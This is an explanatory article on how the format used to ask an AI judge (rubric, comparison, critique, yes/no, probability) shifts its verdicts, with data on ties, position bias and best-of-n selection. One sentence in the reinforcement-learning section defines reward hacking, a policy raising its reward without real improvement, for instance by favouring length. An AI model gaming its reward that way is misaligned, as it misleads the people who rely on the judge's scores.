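# How the way an AI judge is asked changes its verdict: rubrics, comparisons, critiques, yes/no questions and probabilities

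## Five ways to ask an AI judge, and what can go wrong

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates another model's output. Developers use AI judges because human graders are slow and costly, and because many tasks, such as answering a medical question in full sentences, have no answer key for a program to check against. The model being judged is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Some authors call the judge an AI overseer, mostly when its task is to catch bad behaviour.

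Anyone who sets up an AI judge must choose an *elicitation format*, which is how the judge is asked and how it may respond. The judge can give a number, pick the better of two answers or write a paragraph of criticism. Different formats often produce conflicting judgments of the same answer, which can affect whatever the verdict is used for.

### Where the judge sits

The most visible use of AI judges is to evaluate models. In a safety benchmark, testers send a model a fixed set of harmful requests, and a judge labels each reply harmful or not harmful. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) describes one such benchmark, HarmBench, which has 400 requests. The share of replies labeled harmful is the model's headline figure, and testers use it to rank models from safest to least safe.

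Teams also use AI judges to choose training data for other models. A team that can't afford human annotators for thousands of candidate answers can have a judge score them all, then fine-tune a model (train it further) on the best. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, did this with 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts. They kept the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and trained on the top 10, 25 or 50 percent of these, so a one-point difference in score could determine whether an answer was included.

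Best-of-n selection involves no training. The policy writes n answers to one prompt, the judge rates them, and the user receives the one with the highest rating, so only the judge's top choice matters. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses four candidates per prompt. With that many, a judge could rank the three weaker answers correctly among themselves and still rate one of them above the best answer.

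In reinforcement learning, the judge's verdict on the policy's answer becomes a reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small models this way on medical and scientific questions, sampling eight answers to each question and comparing their rewards. A judge that favours long answers does harm here because every update pushes the policy towards length, whereas scoring all eight answers equally high only wastes the comparison. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a policy raises its reward without the improvement that the reward should track.

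### One answer, five ways of asking

Suppose that someone asks a model why the Earth has seasons, and it replies:

> The Earth's axis leans by about 23 degrees. The hemisphere that leans towards the Sun gets longer days and more direct light, so it has summer. The Earth is closest to the Sun in July.

The explanation is right, but the last sentence is wrong, because the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January and farthest away in early July. The error doesn't affect the explanation, so a judge might miss it, notice and forgive it, or mark the answer down heavily. The result depends partly on which of five things the user asks for, which are a grade (with or without a written rubric), a comparison, a critique, a yes or no, or a probability.

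**Rubric grading** checks the answer against a list of written criteria. One item might read: "The answer names the lean of the Earth's axis as the cause of the seasons. True or False?" The judge returns one word for each criterion, and a program combines the words into a score. Zhang, Li and colleagues use a common formula for this. If criterion *k* has weight *w<sub>k</sub>* and the judge's verdict on it is *z<sub>k</sub>*, the score is

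$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k \,\mathbb{I}[z_k = \text{True}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

where the indicator 𝕀 equals 1 for a verdict of True and 0 otherwise. Faults can have negative weights, and the denominator leaves these out. Give the seasons answer 5 points for the axis and 3 for longer days and more direct light, and it scores 8/8, a perfect mark. Add a third criterion, "The answer contains a false statement about the Earth's orbit", with a weight of −4, and the score drops to 4/8. The July error costs something only if the author of the rubric thought of it.

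Plain *absolute scoring* is grading without a rubric. It also produces a number, but the judge decides how to weigh the answer's qualities. Asked to "Rate this answer from 1 to 5", the judge might reply 4, which doesn't show whether it took off the point for July. Gondara and colleagues asked their judges to consider helpfulness, correctness, completeness and clarity before giving such a rating. That is still absolute scoring, because the judge gives no separate verdict on any of the four. The literature uses the word "rubric" loosely. Zhang's safety study, for example, uses it for a prompt that defines harm and then asks for a single overall verdict.

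For a **pairwise preference**, the judge needs a second answer. Suppose answer B is "The Earth's axis leans, so sunlight falls more directly on each half of the planet at different times of year." It is less detailed than the first answer but contains no error. The prompt is "Which answer is better? Reply A, B or TIE". To choose, the judge has to weigh accuracy against detail, but nobody has specified how much each should count, and the verdict doesn't show how the judge weighed them. Some versions also ask how much better the preferred answer is. Gondara and colleagues, for example, let the judge choose among five verdicts, from "A much better" to "B much better".

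An **open critique** lets the judge comment on any part of the answer. The prompt "Assess the strengths and faults of this answer" might produce "Clear on the cause of the seasons. The last sentence is wrong; the Earth is closest to the Sun in January." This is the only format here that lets the judge describe a fault that nobody asked about. A person can use the critique as written, but a training algorithm also needs a verdict, which can come from the same judge (before or after the critique) or from a second model that reads the critique.

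**Yes/no verification** asks whether the answer has one stated property: "Does this answer contain a factual error? Reply yes or no." If the answer does contain an error, the correct output is "yes". The question can also be asked with the opposite *polarity*, "Is this answer free of factual errors?", which makes the correct output "no". A judge that consistently recognizes the error should get both right. If it gets one wrong, the cause is hard to find because a single "yes" combines a verdict, a particular word and a particular place in the printed list of options, as Huang (2026) points out in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*.

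**Probability elicitation** asks for a degree of belief. The judge can state it, for example by answering "85 percent" to "How probable is it that this answer contains a factual error?" An engineer can also calculate it from the probabilities that a language model computes for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) before writing it. If the yes/no question gives "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.18, the judge's implied belief is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.18), or 80 percent. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) used the probabilities of scores from 1 to 7 to compute a weighted average, which can separate two answers that would both have received a 5. Either kind of probability is useful only to the extent that it is *calibrated*, meaning that about 80 percent of the answers to which the judge assigns an 80 percent chance of error should contain one.

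These formats can overlap. A rubric with True or False verdicts is a set of yes/no questions, and a pairwise comparison can also include a confidence score.

### Position, verbosity and presupposition

A judge shows a *position effect* when its verdict changes with the order of the answers, the options or the criteria. Suppose it prefers the seasons answer when that answer comes first, labeled A, but prefers the other answer when the two are swapped. It has picked A both times, but you can't see this pattern without the swap, because each verdict on its own looks like a judgment of quality.

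Length that adds no quality can also change a verdict, which is called the *verbosity effect*. For example, we could add this sentence to the seasons answer: "In short, it is the lean of the axis that gives us the seasons we experience over the course of the year." It contributes nothing and leaves the July error in place, so if the score rises from 3 to 4, the padding caused the increase. Tests of this effect have to keep the content constant, since longer answers are often actually better. Tripathi and colleagues did this by rewriting answers in ways that should not matter under the judge's stated criterion, and found that these changes swayed comparisons more easily than absolute scores.

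The *presupposition effect* comes from an assumption built into the question. "Which factual error in this answer is the most serious?" assumes that there is at least one. For the seasons answer, that assumption is true. If we correct July to January and ask again, a judge that still names an error has relied on the assumption instead of the evidence. Polarity is a separate matter, since a question can ask about the presence of a fault without assuming it, as in "Does this answer contain a factual error?"

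### Equivalent questions, different answers

A good judge would meet the ideal that decision theorists call *procedure invariance*, which means that equivalent ways of asking for a judgment give the same judgment. A judge can find, without contradicting itself, that the seasons answer contains an error and is still better than answer B, because those are different questions. But if it gives the seasons answer a 4 and B a 3 on overall quality, it should also prefer the seasons answer when asked to compare the two on overall quality. A position effect breaks this rule directly, and a verbosity effect breaks it when padding makes an answer win the comparison but doesn't change the scores.

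Psychologists found more than fifty years ago that people break the rule. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, and the riskier bet offered a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. On average, each pays about $3.95. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. If choices and prices both reflect how much a student values a bet, the chosen bet should also get the higher price. Yet 127 of the 173 students put the higher price on the riskier bet whenever they had chosen the safer one.

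Carelessness doesn't explain the reversals, because it would have produced mistakes in both directions, and 144 of the students never made the opposite reversal. Indifference doesn't explain them either, since the students reported equally strong preferences in the pairs where they reversed. When 14 others played for real money after long individual instruction, they still chose the safer bet and priced the riskier one higher in 32 percent of cases. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) then repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where experienced gamblers made the same reversals.

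Their explanation was that a person who has to name a price starts from the amount to win, which is already in dollars, and adjusts it downwards for the bet's other features. A person choosing between bets has no such starting point. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, fits this account well. The larger the riskier bet's prize relative to the safer one's, the more people priced it higher (a correlation of 0.55), while the same ratio was almost uncorrelated with which bet they chose (−0.03). Differences in the amount to lose affected choices but not prices. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988, reprinted 2012), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic proposed more generally that the weight people put on each attribute depends on the kind of response they have to give. If something similar holds for AI judges, asking the same question many times and averaging the replies will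 not remove the problem, because the format biases every reply in the same direction.

Survey researchers study the effects of question wording with split-ballot experiments, which put two versions of a question to comparable samples of people. Schuman and Presser's (1984) data archive, *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980*, holds more than 200 experiments from 34 surveys. Kalton and Schuman (1982) review several results in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* that have close counterparts in AI judging. When asked what they most wanted in a job, 59.1 percent of respondents given a printed list of five options picked important work that gives "a feeling of accomplishment", but only 21.3 percent of those answering in their own words gave a comparable reply. A rubric and an open critique could differ in the same way. Another experiment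 showed the same problem that yes/no questions pose for AI judges, as 59.6 percent agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, but only 43.2 percent disagreed with the reverse statement.

Answers to factual questions shifted as well as opinions. When one survey asked whether family income was more than $5,000, then $7,500, and so on upwards until the respondent said no, 37.5 percent reported $15,000 or more. When another version started at $25,000 and worked down, 63.7 percent did.

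Survey analysts distrusted the raw percentages, so they compared groups instead, hoping that the effect of the question would cancel out. Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, called this the assumption of "form-resistant correlation". Kalton and Schuman judged it often reasonable but sometimes false. People who use AI judges make the same assumption when they say that a benchmark's absolute scores mean little but its ranking of models can be trusted.

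Preference reversals also occur in language models. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines a *score-comparison inconsistency* for two answers that a judge has both scored and compared. It occurs when the higher-scoring answer fails to win the comparison, or when the scores are equal but the comparison names a winner. Counting ties makes the definition strict. A judge with only five possible scores will often tie two answers that it can tell apart side by side, which is a limit of the scale more than a contradiction. Outright reversals, in which the lower-scoring answer wins, are closer to the gambling experiments and seem to be less common. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), questions about single offers and questions about pairs of offers led to opposite choices in one to six of 48 comparisons (2.1 to 12.5 percent), depending on the model. This is far below the rate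 among the students, though those experimenters had designed their bets to provoke reversals.

Repeating a question does not test for any of these problems. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer will give the same verdict each time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected 541,000 judgments from 21 models and found that high agreement between repeated runs often masked severe position bias.

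### Why the format goes unnoticed

Most users of AI judges never see these effects because they use only one format. Gondara and colleagues observe that people building data pipelines usually choose the format once, for convenience, and rarely test it against another. Zhang makes the same complaint about safety benchmarks, whose designers tend to treat the judge's prompt as an implementation detail. The format is then a hidden variable that affects the result, but because it stays constant throughout the study, readers attribute its effect to something else.

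An effect of the format can be mistaken for a difference between judges. Gondara and colleagues tested three judges with five formats and found that format accounted for 97 percent of the variation in how often scores tied, and the choice of judge for less than 1 percent. A team that tried one judge with accept/reject verdicts and another with a 0–100 scale would probably conclude that the second judge makes finer distinctions, even though most of the difference came from the scale.

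In other cases, the effect of the judge's instructions can be mistaken for a property of the model being tested. Zhang had one judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4-6, grade the same replies from six models under 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3 percent to 37.5 percent, depending on the version. The ranking of the models was more stable than the rates. DeepSeek V3 came out least safe and MiniMax M2 safest almost regardless of the prompt, but models in the middle changed places. In 84 percent of Zhang's resamples of the data, at least two prompts led to opposite rankings of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6.

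In Zhang's experiment, half of the 12 prompts told the judge to check a reply claim by claim, and half asked for one overall verdict. This difference moved the average harmful rate by only about 3 points, from 10.7 to 13.6 percent. Rewording a prompt while keeping its structure and framing moved a model's rate by 10.8 points on average. A study that tests one rubric prompt against one comparison prompt may therefore be measuring the effect of wording rather than format. The experiment also had no correct labels, so it cannot show which prompt was most accurate. Split-ballot studies of opinion have the same limitation. Planted errors such as the July sentence help because the right verdict is known in advance.

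## Ties and fine distinctions: what each format lets a judge express

A judge might score the seasons answer and a corrected copy that puts the Earth closest to the Sun in January. If it notices the error in the original but considers it minor, it says yes when asked whether each answer is acceptable, and it rates both 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 because the error isn't worth a whole point. The judge can report that the corrected copy is better only if it has a finer scale or sees the two side by side. A tied score therefore doesn't show whether the judge found the answers equally good or the format was too coarse to record the difference.

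*TrustJudge* formalizes this argument. Under *greedy decoding*, a judge writes only its most probable score. Suppose the judge gives the original a 90 percent chance of a 4 and a 10 percent chance of a 5, and gives the corrected copy 55 and 45 percent. The average scores are 4.1 and 4.45, but the judge writes 4 both times.

### Counting ties

The *tie rate* is the share of answer pairs to which the judge gives the same score. If a fraction *p<sub>i</sub>* of all answers get score *i*, then two answers drawn at random tie with probability *T*, and the inverse of *T* is the *effective number of levels*, *D*:

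$$T = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad D = \frac{1}{T}$$

A judge that accepts half of all answers has a tie rate of 0.5 and two effective levels. If it accepts 90 percent, the tie rate rises to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 and the effective number of levels drops to 1.2, so its verdicts distinguish only 18 percent of pairs of answers. A scale with *K* levels has *K* effective levels only when the judge uses all of them equally often.

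Counting the different scores a judge gives would be simpler but misleading, because a score used once counts as much as one used thousands of times. In the scoring-format experiment by Gondara and colleagues, the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 37 of the 101 possible scores on a 0–100 scale, but four of them (85, 75, 45 and 65) made up 70 percent of its verdicts. The count also depends on sample size. It fell to about 28 in random thirds of the data, while the effective number of levels barely changed.

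Gondara and colleagues had three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B) score the same 15,406 answers in five formats. Three formats were absolute (accept or reject, a 1–5 rating and a 0–100 score), and two used comparisons. In the anchored format, the judge compared each answer with one fixed answer to the same prompt, chosen from slightly above the middle in quality. In the tournament, it compared every pair of answers to a prompt once, and each answer's score was its average result. The reference was GPT-4's existing scores for these answers, so the last column below measures agreement with another model, not with people. Each range covers the three judges.

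| Format | Pairs that tie | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for first place | Top choice matches GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept/reject | 50–58% | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1–5 rating | 24–30% | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0–100 score | 10–14% | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |
| Anchored comparison | 26–37% | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% | 40–53% |
| Tournament | 4–7% | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% | 38–54% |

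With accept/reject verdicts, more than three quarters of prompts had no single best answer, so a program looking for one had to pick at random. The 0–100 scale did better, but it was equivalent to only 7 to 12 levels. The higher estimates, 9 to 12, come from a second measure that gives rarely used scores more weight. That is two or three times as many levels as the 1–5 rating, although the scale offers twenty times as many numbers. The main reason for the gap is that the judges rounded their scores. Multiples of five made up 75 percent of Nemotron's scores, 96 percent of Qwen's and almost all of DeepSeek's.

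Fewer ties don't always mean better judgments. Nemotron's tournament produced a tie for first place in only 4 percent of prompts, yet its top choice matched GPT-4's 38 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent expected from random picks. Nemotron strongly favoured whichever answer came first, so position decided many of its fine distinctions.

### How much is the format and how much is the judge

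Format accounts for 97 percent of the variation in tie rates, but much of that is arithmetic. A scale with *K* levels can't have a tie rate below 1/*K*, so accept/reject verdicts tie at least half the time, while a 0–100 scale could in principle tie as little as 1 percent of the time. Any set of judges would therefore show a large gap between the two formats.

Gondara and colleagues acknowledge this and tried to remove it. When they divided the effective number of levels by the number available, format still explained 96 percent of the variation (85 percent on a logarithmic scale). All three judges used most of the capacity of the two short scales but only 7 to 10 percent of the long one's. But when they measured how far each tie rate lay above its minimum, format's share dropped to 54 percent, and 41 percent could not be attributed to either format or judge alone. The rounding habit seems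 to be common, but a team has to measure how a particular judge uses a particular scale. The results also depend on greedy decoding, since scores averaged over the judge's probabilities would rarely tie.

The choice of judge matters much more for whether the verdicts are right. It explained 49 percent of the variation in how often the top choice matched GPT-4's, while the format explained 39 percent. Nearly all of the judge's share came from Nemotron, which was worse than the other two in every format. Even so, Nemotron with a 0–100 scale matched GPT-4's top choice more often (54 percent) than the two better judges with accept/reject verdicts (51 percent).

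### Choosing a grading scale

Two other studies recommend short scales, even though longer ones produce fewer ties. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *npj Artificial Intelligence*), twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The study compared the students' average with the models' average using an intraclass correlation coefficient. This coefficient reaches 1 only when both sides give the same numbers, and it falls if one side is consistently more generous, even if both rank the items in the same order. Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale (0.853), slightly lower on 0–100 (0.840) and lowest on 0–10 (0.805).

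This is compatible with the tie results. Raters could use fractions, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the experiment varied the range of the numbers, not how many levels there were. A judge could also match human scores well and still tie most close pairs. The students may be partly responsible for the dip at 0–10, since they agreed with one another least on that scale (0.941), while the models agreed with one another slightly more on it than on the other two (0.950). The best scale also varied by task (0–100 for rating how similar two sentences are, 0–10 for open-ended chat questions), but with only 25 items per task these differences could easily be noise.

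A second experiment by Li and colleagues is more informative for comparing results across studies. They had each model score 5,497 items on all three scales, converted the scores to a common range and checked whether they matched. The scores nearly matched on questions about moral choices, with an average coefficient of 0.96. On the open-ended chat questions the average was 0.74, and the smallest model, Mistral-7B, reached only 0.48, so for that kind of task a score of 4 out of 5 is not equivalent to 80 out of 100.

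The second recommendation comes from *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use long-term memories. The paper compared scales with 5 to 10 points on 30 samples and chose 5 points because three judges gave identical scores in 40 percent of cases, against 13 percent on the 10-point scale. Part of that drop is due to chance, since three judges choosing at random would all agree once in 25 cases on a 5-point scale and once in 100 on a 10-point scale. Relative to the length of the scale, the spread between the judges' scores grew only from 0.073 to 0.088. Exact agreement is a poor way to choose a scale because it favors coarse scales, which give different answers the same score.

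*TrustJudge* reports that a judge's scores conflicted with its comparisons less often as the scale grew from 5 to 10 to 100 points. But equal scores can count as a conflict in that paper, so longer scales would lower the conflict rate by reducing ties, even if outright reversals stayed just as common.

A long scale also helps little if the judge uses only the top of it. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), answers that GPT-4 preferred nearly always scored high, often above 8 out of 10, but the answers it rejected scored only slightly lower. Agreement with GPT-4 was high when ties counted as correct (92.6 percent in one case) but far lower when the preferred answer had to score strictly higher.

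### Why a rank correlation can hide ties

To check whether a judge ranks answers well, researchers often compare its ranking with a trusted one using *Kendall's tau*. The calculation goes through every pair of answers. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same answer ahead and discordant if they disagree. With *C* concordant pairs, *D* discordant pairs and *n*<sub>0</sub> pairs in total, the two common versions are

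$$\tau_a = \frac{C-D}{n_0}, \qquad \tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(n_0-n_1)(n_0-n_2)}}$$

where *n*<sub>1</sub> is the number of pairs that the judge ties and *n*<sub>2</sub> the number that the reference ties.

Gondara and colleagues show the difference with three answers whose true order is a, b, c. A binary judge accepts a and b and rejects c, which gives two concordant pairs (a above c and b above c), no discordant pairs and one tie (a and b). Tau-a is 2/3, or about 0.67, while tau-b is 2/√(2 × 3), or about 0.82. But a program that uses these verdicts to find the best answer has to choose between a and b at random, so it is wrong half the time.

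Tau-a takes this coin toss into account. If the toss favours a, the order is a, b, c and tau is 1. If it favours b, the order is b, a, c and tau is 1/3. The average of the two is 2/3, which equals tau-a. Tau-b instead shrinks the denominator for every pair that the judge fails to separate, so ties lower a coarse scale's score less.

On real data, this can make the same format look best or worst. By tau-b, accept/reject was DeepSeek's best format at 0.55, against 0.53 for the 1–5 rating and 0.52 for the 0–100 score. By tau-a, it was the worst of all five formats at 0.22, against 0.34 for the rating and 0.38 for the score. A team that used tau-b to choose a format for selecting answers would have picked accept/reject, which left most of the choices to chance.

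Tau-a isn't ideal for selection either. If the correct order of three answers is a, b, c, a judge that ranks them a, c, b has a tau of only 1/3 under both versions but always picks the best answer. If only the top answer matters, counting how often the judge picks it is more direct.

Penalizing ties is complicated because some ties are correct. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, studied automatic measures of translation quality and objected that existing versions of tau gave no credit for correctly scoring two translations as equal. In their example, one measure gets 1 of 15 pairs wrong and another gets 6 wrong, but tau scores the first about the same as the second or lower. They also found that sorting a measure's scores into a few equal-width buckets could greatly raise its correlation. Part of that gain was an artefact, because groups in which every translation tied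 dropped out of the average.

### Picking the best of several answers

Ties are especially harmful in best-of-n selection, where the user receives only one answer. Eddie Landesberg studied this case in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from similar Llama models. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the dataset included a reference score for each.

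GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference over all the answers, which many teams would accept, but the correlation fell to 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average. Some prompts get worse answers than others from every model, and a judge that gives low scores to all four answers on those prompts will agree with the reference even if it can't identify the best one. Differences between prompts made up 74 percent of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81 percent in the reference.

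To measure what this costs, Landesberg calculated *recovery*, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

Here *Q* is the average quality of the answers that each method picks. If four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, choosing at random gives 0.74 on average and always choosing the best gives 0.90. A judge that gives all four the same score also gets 0.74, so its recovery is zero. GPT-5's recovery was 21 percent, and it found the best answer for 31.6 percent of prompts, not much more than the 25 percent from guessing.

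GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and tied 66.5 percent of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, while the reference tied 16.1 percent. Adjusting the scores afterwards can't break these ties, because a formula that depends only on the score gives the same result for equal scores. When Landesberg recalibrated five judges in this way, their overall correlation with the reference rose by about 23 percent on average, but recovery didn't improve. Scoring each answer five times and averaging reduced ties for first place from 99 to 29 percent of prompts in a sample of 500, but accuracy rose by only three percentage points.

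Comparisons helped more. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge each of 7,000 pairs of answers twice, once by scoring the answers separately and once by choosing A, B or a tie. Comparing reduced ties from 59.8 to 3.9 percent and raised recovery from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. In 3,662 pairs, the two scores were equal but the reference preferred one answer. When GPT-5 compared these answers directly, it named a winner for nearly all the pairs and was right 78.5 percent of the time, so it could often tell which answer was better even when its separate scores didn't show it.

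These recovery figures are higher because choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four, and because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer that was easy to spot. Both formats faced the same pairs, however. A better judge can also do well without comparisons. With ordinary 0–100 scores on the same sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 recovered 69.4 percent, while Llama-3.3-70B recovered 18.6 percent.

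The evidence for choosing among four answers is mixed. When Landesberg combined the available comparisons into a ranking, recovery rose from 20.7 to 51.3 percent, but almost no prompt had all six of the comparisons that four answers require. In a stricter test with all six, comparisons did worse than scores. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery fell from 26.2 to 12.3 percent over 100 prompts, and GPT-5's fell from 79.8 to 68.6 percent over 40 prompts. Comparing also used more than twice as many tokens with both models. The samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8 percent is so far above its 21 percent in the main experiment that the choices in the two tests can't be equally hard. Still, the results show that comparing doesn't always beat scoring.

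Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, offer a possible explanation. They selected the best of eight solutions to mathematics, chess and general-knowledge problems. In one method, each judge approved or rejected a solution on a different aspect, such as logical soundness, and the solution with the most approvals won. Five judges produce a score from 0 to 5, so yes/no verdicts can make finer distinctions when they are added up. In another, the same judges each compared two solutions at a time on their assigned aspect, and the majority decided which one advanced in a knockout tournament.

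Comparing by aspect beat counting approvals in all 15 combinations of model and task. Guan and Du tested ten of these margins, and only seven were clearly larger than chance. For solutions by GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 78.0 to 82.7 percent on competition mathematics and from 62.0 to 70.0 percent on finding legal chess moves. But when the judge was asked only which solution was better, with five votes per match, accuracy was 69.3 and 61.7 percent. This plain comparison did worse than counting approvals in nine of ten cases. A comparison forces the judge to report a difference, but the judge also needs guidance on which differences to look for. Comparing can use up to four times as many input tokens as counting approvals, because each match shows two solutions in both orders.

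### When ties matter less

Gondara and colleagues also tested whether a coarse format produces worse training data. They fine-tuned 66 copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on data selected at random, by length, or by DeepSeek's scores in one of the five formats. Each trained model then answered 300 new prompts, and four judges compared its answers with strong reference answers.

Using a judge to select half of the data worked better than random selection with three formats (the 1–5 rating, the 0–100 score and the anchored comparison). All four judges gave these formats win rates 4 to 11 percentage points higher than random selection. Adjusting for answer length and formatting changed these gains by less than 2 points.

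No format beat another according to more than one of the four judges, even though the formats selected mostly different data. The overlap between two formats averaged 2 percent of all the examples either had selected at the strictest setting, and 15 percent at the loosest. Many different selections were apparently good enough. When a best-of-n system picks at random between two acceptable answers, the user can miss the better one, but a model can learn much the same thing from a training set that contains either answer.

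However, the experiment can't show that the formats are equally good, because it could reliably detect only differences of about 3 to 5 points or more. Models trained on accept/reject selections scored below those trained on 1–5 selections in all 12 comparisons, and below those trained on 0–100 selections in 11 of 12, as expected from the tie rates. All the training data came from DeepSeek's scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether the format would matter more with a weaker judge.

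## Order effects in comparisons, score lists and criteria

Comparing answers directly breaks many of the ties that occur when a judge scores them separately, but some of the resulting preferences come from the order in which the judge sees the answers. Grading one answer at a time doesn't entirely avoid order effects, because a rubric also has to list its scores and criteria in some order.

### The swap test

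To detect a position effect, testers show the judge the same pair twice and exchange the answers the second time. Gondara and colleagues turned each verdict into a number from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better"), which lets them measure the effect as well as detect it. A preference for an answer follows the answer, so its sign flips when the answer moves from slot A to slot B. A preference for a slot stays the same. If *q* is the judge's preference for the answer that starts in slot A, and *b* is its bias towards slot A, the two verdicts are

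$$v_{\text{fwd}} = q + b, \qquad v_{\text{rev}} = -q + b$$

Subtracting one from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the preference:

$$q = \frac{v_{\text{fwd}} - v_{\text{rev}}}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{v_{\text{fwd}} + v_{\text{rev}}}{2}$$

Suppose the seasons answer starts in slot A and the forward verdict is +1.2. After the swap the verdict is −0.4, which favours slot B, where the seasons answer now is. Then *q* = (1.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.8 and *b* = (1.2 − 0.4)/2 = 0.4. The judge does prefer the seasons answer, but a third of its original margin came from the slot. (A single verdict is a whole number, so fractions like these are averages.)

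The forward verdict alone can't show this. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalent result for a judge's probabilities, namely that one order gives only the sum of preference and bias and that using both orders separates them.

### Which slot judges favour

Gondara and colleagues ran 500 of their anchored comparisons in both orders with each judge. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B favoured the answer in the second slot (*b* = −0.33), and Nemotron favoured the first much more strongly (*b* = +0.89). Nemotron's preferences also had little to do with quality. They had a correlation of 0.10 with GPT-4's ratings of how far each answer differed from the anchor, compared with 0.44 for DeepSeek and 0.37 for Qwen.

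In another 4,000 comparisons, both slots held the same answer, so any verdict other than a tie had to come from position. Qwen returned a tie 99.6 percent of the time and DeepSeek 95.8 percent, but Nemotron did so only 42.3 percent of the time, and its average verdict was +0.92. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that older judges always returned a tie for identical answers, although most favoured the first slot when the answers differed.

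Nemotron's +0.92 is close to the +0.89 from the swap test, so its bias behaves like a constant, unlike DeepSeek's and Qwen's. DeepSeek gave a verdict other than a tie in 4.2 percent of its self-comparisons. Each verdict is at most 2 in size, so its average slot bias there was at most 0.08, well below 0.33. Its bias seems to appear mainly when the answers differ. A team that tested only identical answers would wrongly conclude that DeepSeek and Qwen have almost no position effect.

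These biases affected which answers won the tournament, because the answer listed earlier in the dataset always went in slot A. Among four answers, the first-listed was in slot A in all three of its matches, the second in two, the third in one and the last in none. If we add up the verdicts, a bias of *b* changes the four totals by 3*b*, *b*, −*b* and −3*b*. With Nemotron's bias, the first answer starts more than 5 points ahead of the last, on a scale from −6 to +6. Listing order had almost no relation to quality, so an unbiased judge would have picked each position about 25 percent of the time. Nemotron picked the first-listed answer in 67.5 percent of prompts with four answers, and DeepSeek picked the last-listed in 44.6 percent.

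Zhang, Meng and colleagues ran the swap test on pairs of news summaries, with three judges that could answer A, B or tie. The table shows the number of pairs on which order changed the verdict. In the last column, a negative number means a bias towards the second slot.

| Judge | Chose first slot both times | Chose second slot both times | Other inconsistent verdicts | Fitted bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
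| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | −0.57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | −2.35 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same slot in both orders for 795 pairs, and it chose the second slot in all but one of them. For DeepSeek, a small bias towards the second slot is more plausible than none. A split of 68 to 38 would be unlikely by chance, and Gondara and colleagues found that the same judge also favoured the second slot on different material. The paper nevertheless treats DeepSeek as practically unbiased, because the uncertainty range around its estimate of −0.11 includes zero.

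*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of swapped comparisons, with more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges in both orders. The bias again differed between judges in size and direction, so no standard correction, such as deducting a little from whichever answer comes first, would work for all of them.

### Score lists and criteria

A judge that grades a single answer has no second answer to favour, but it may still favour a score because of its place in the rubric. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that a rubric with a description for each score amounts to a multiple-choice question. To give a 4, the judge has to choose the fourth option when the list runs from 1 to 5, and the second when it runs from 5 to 1.

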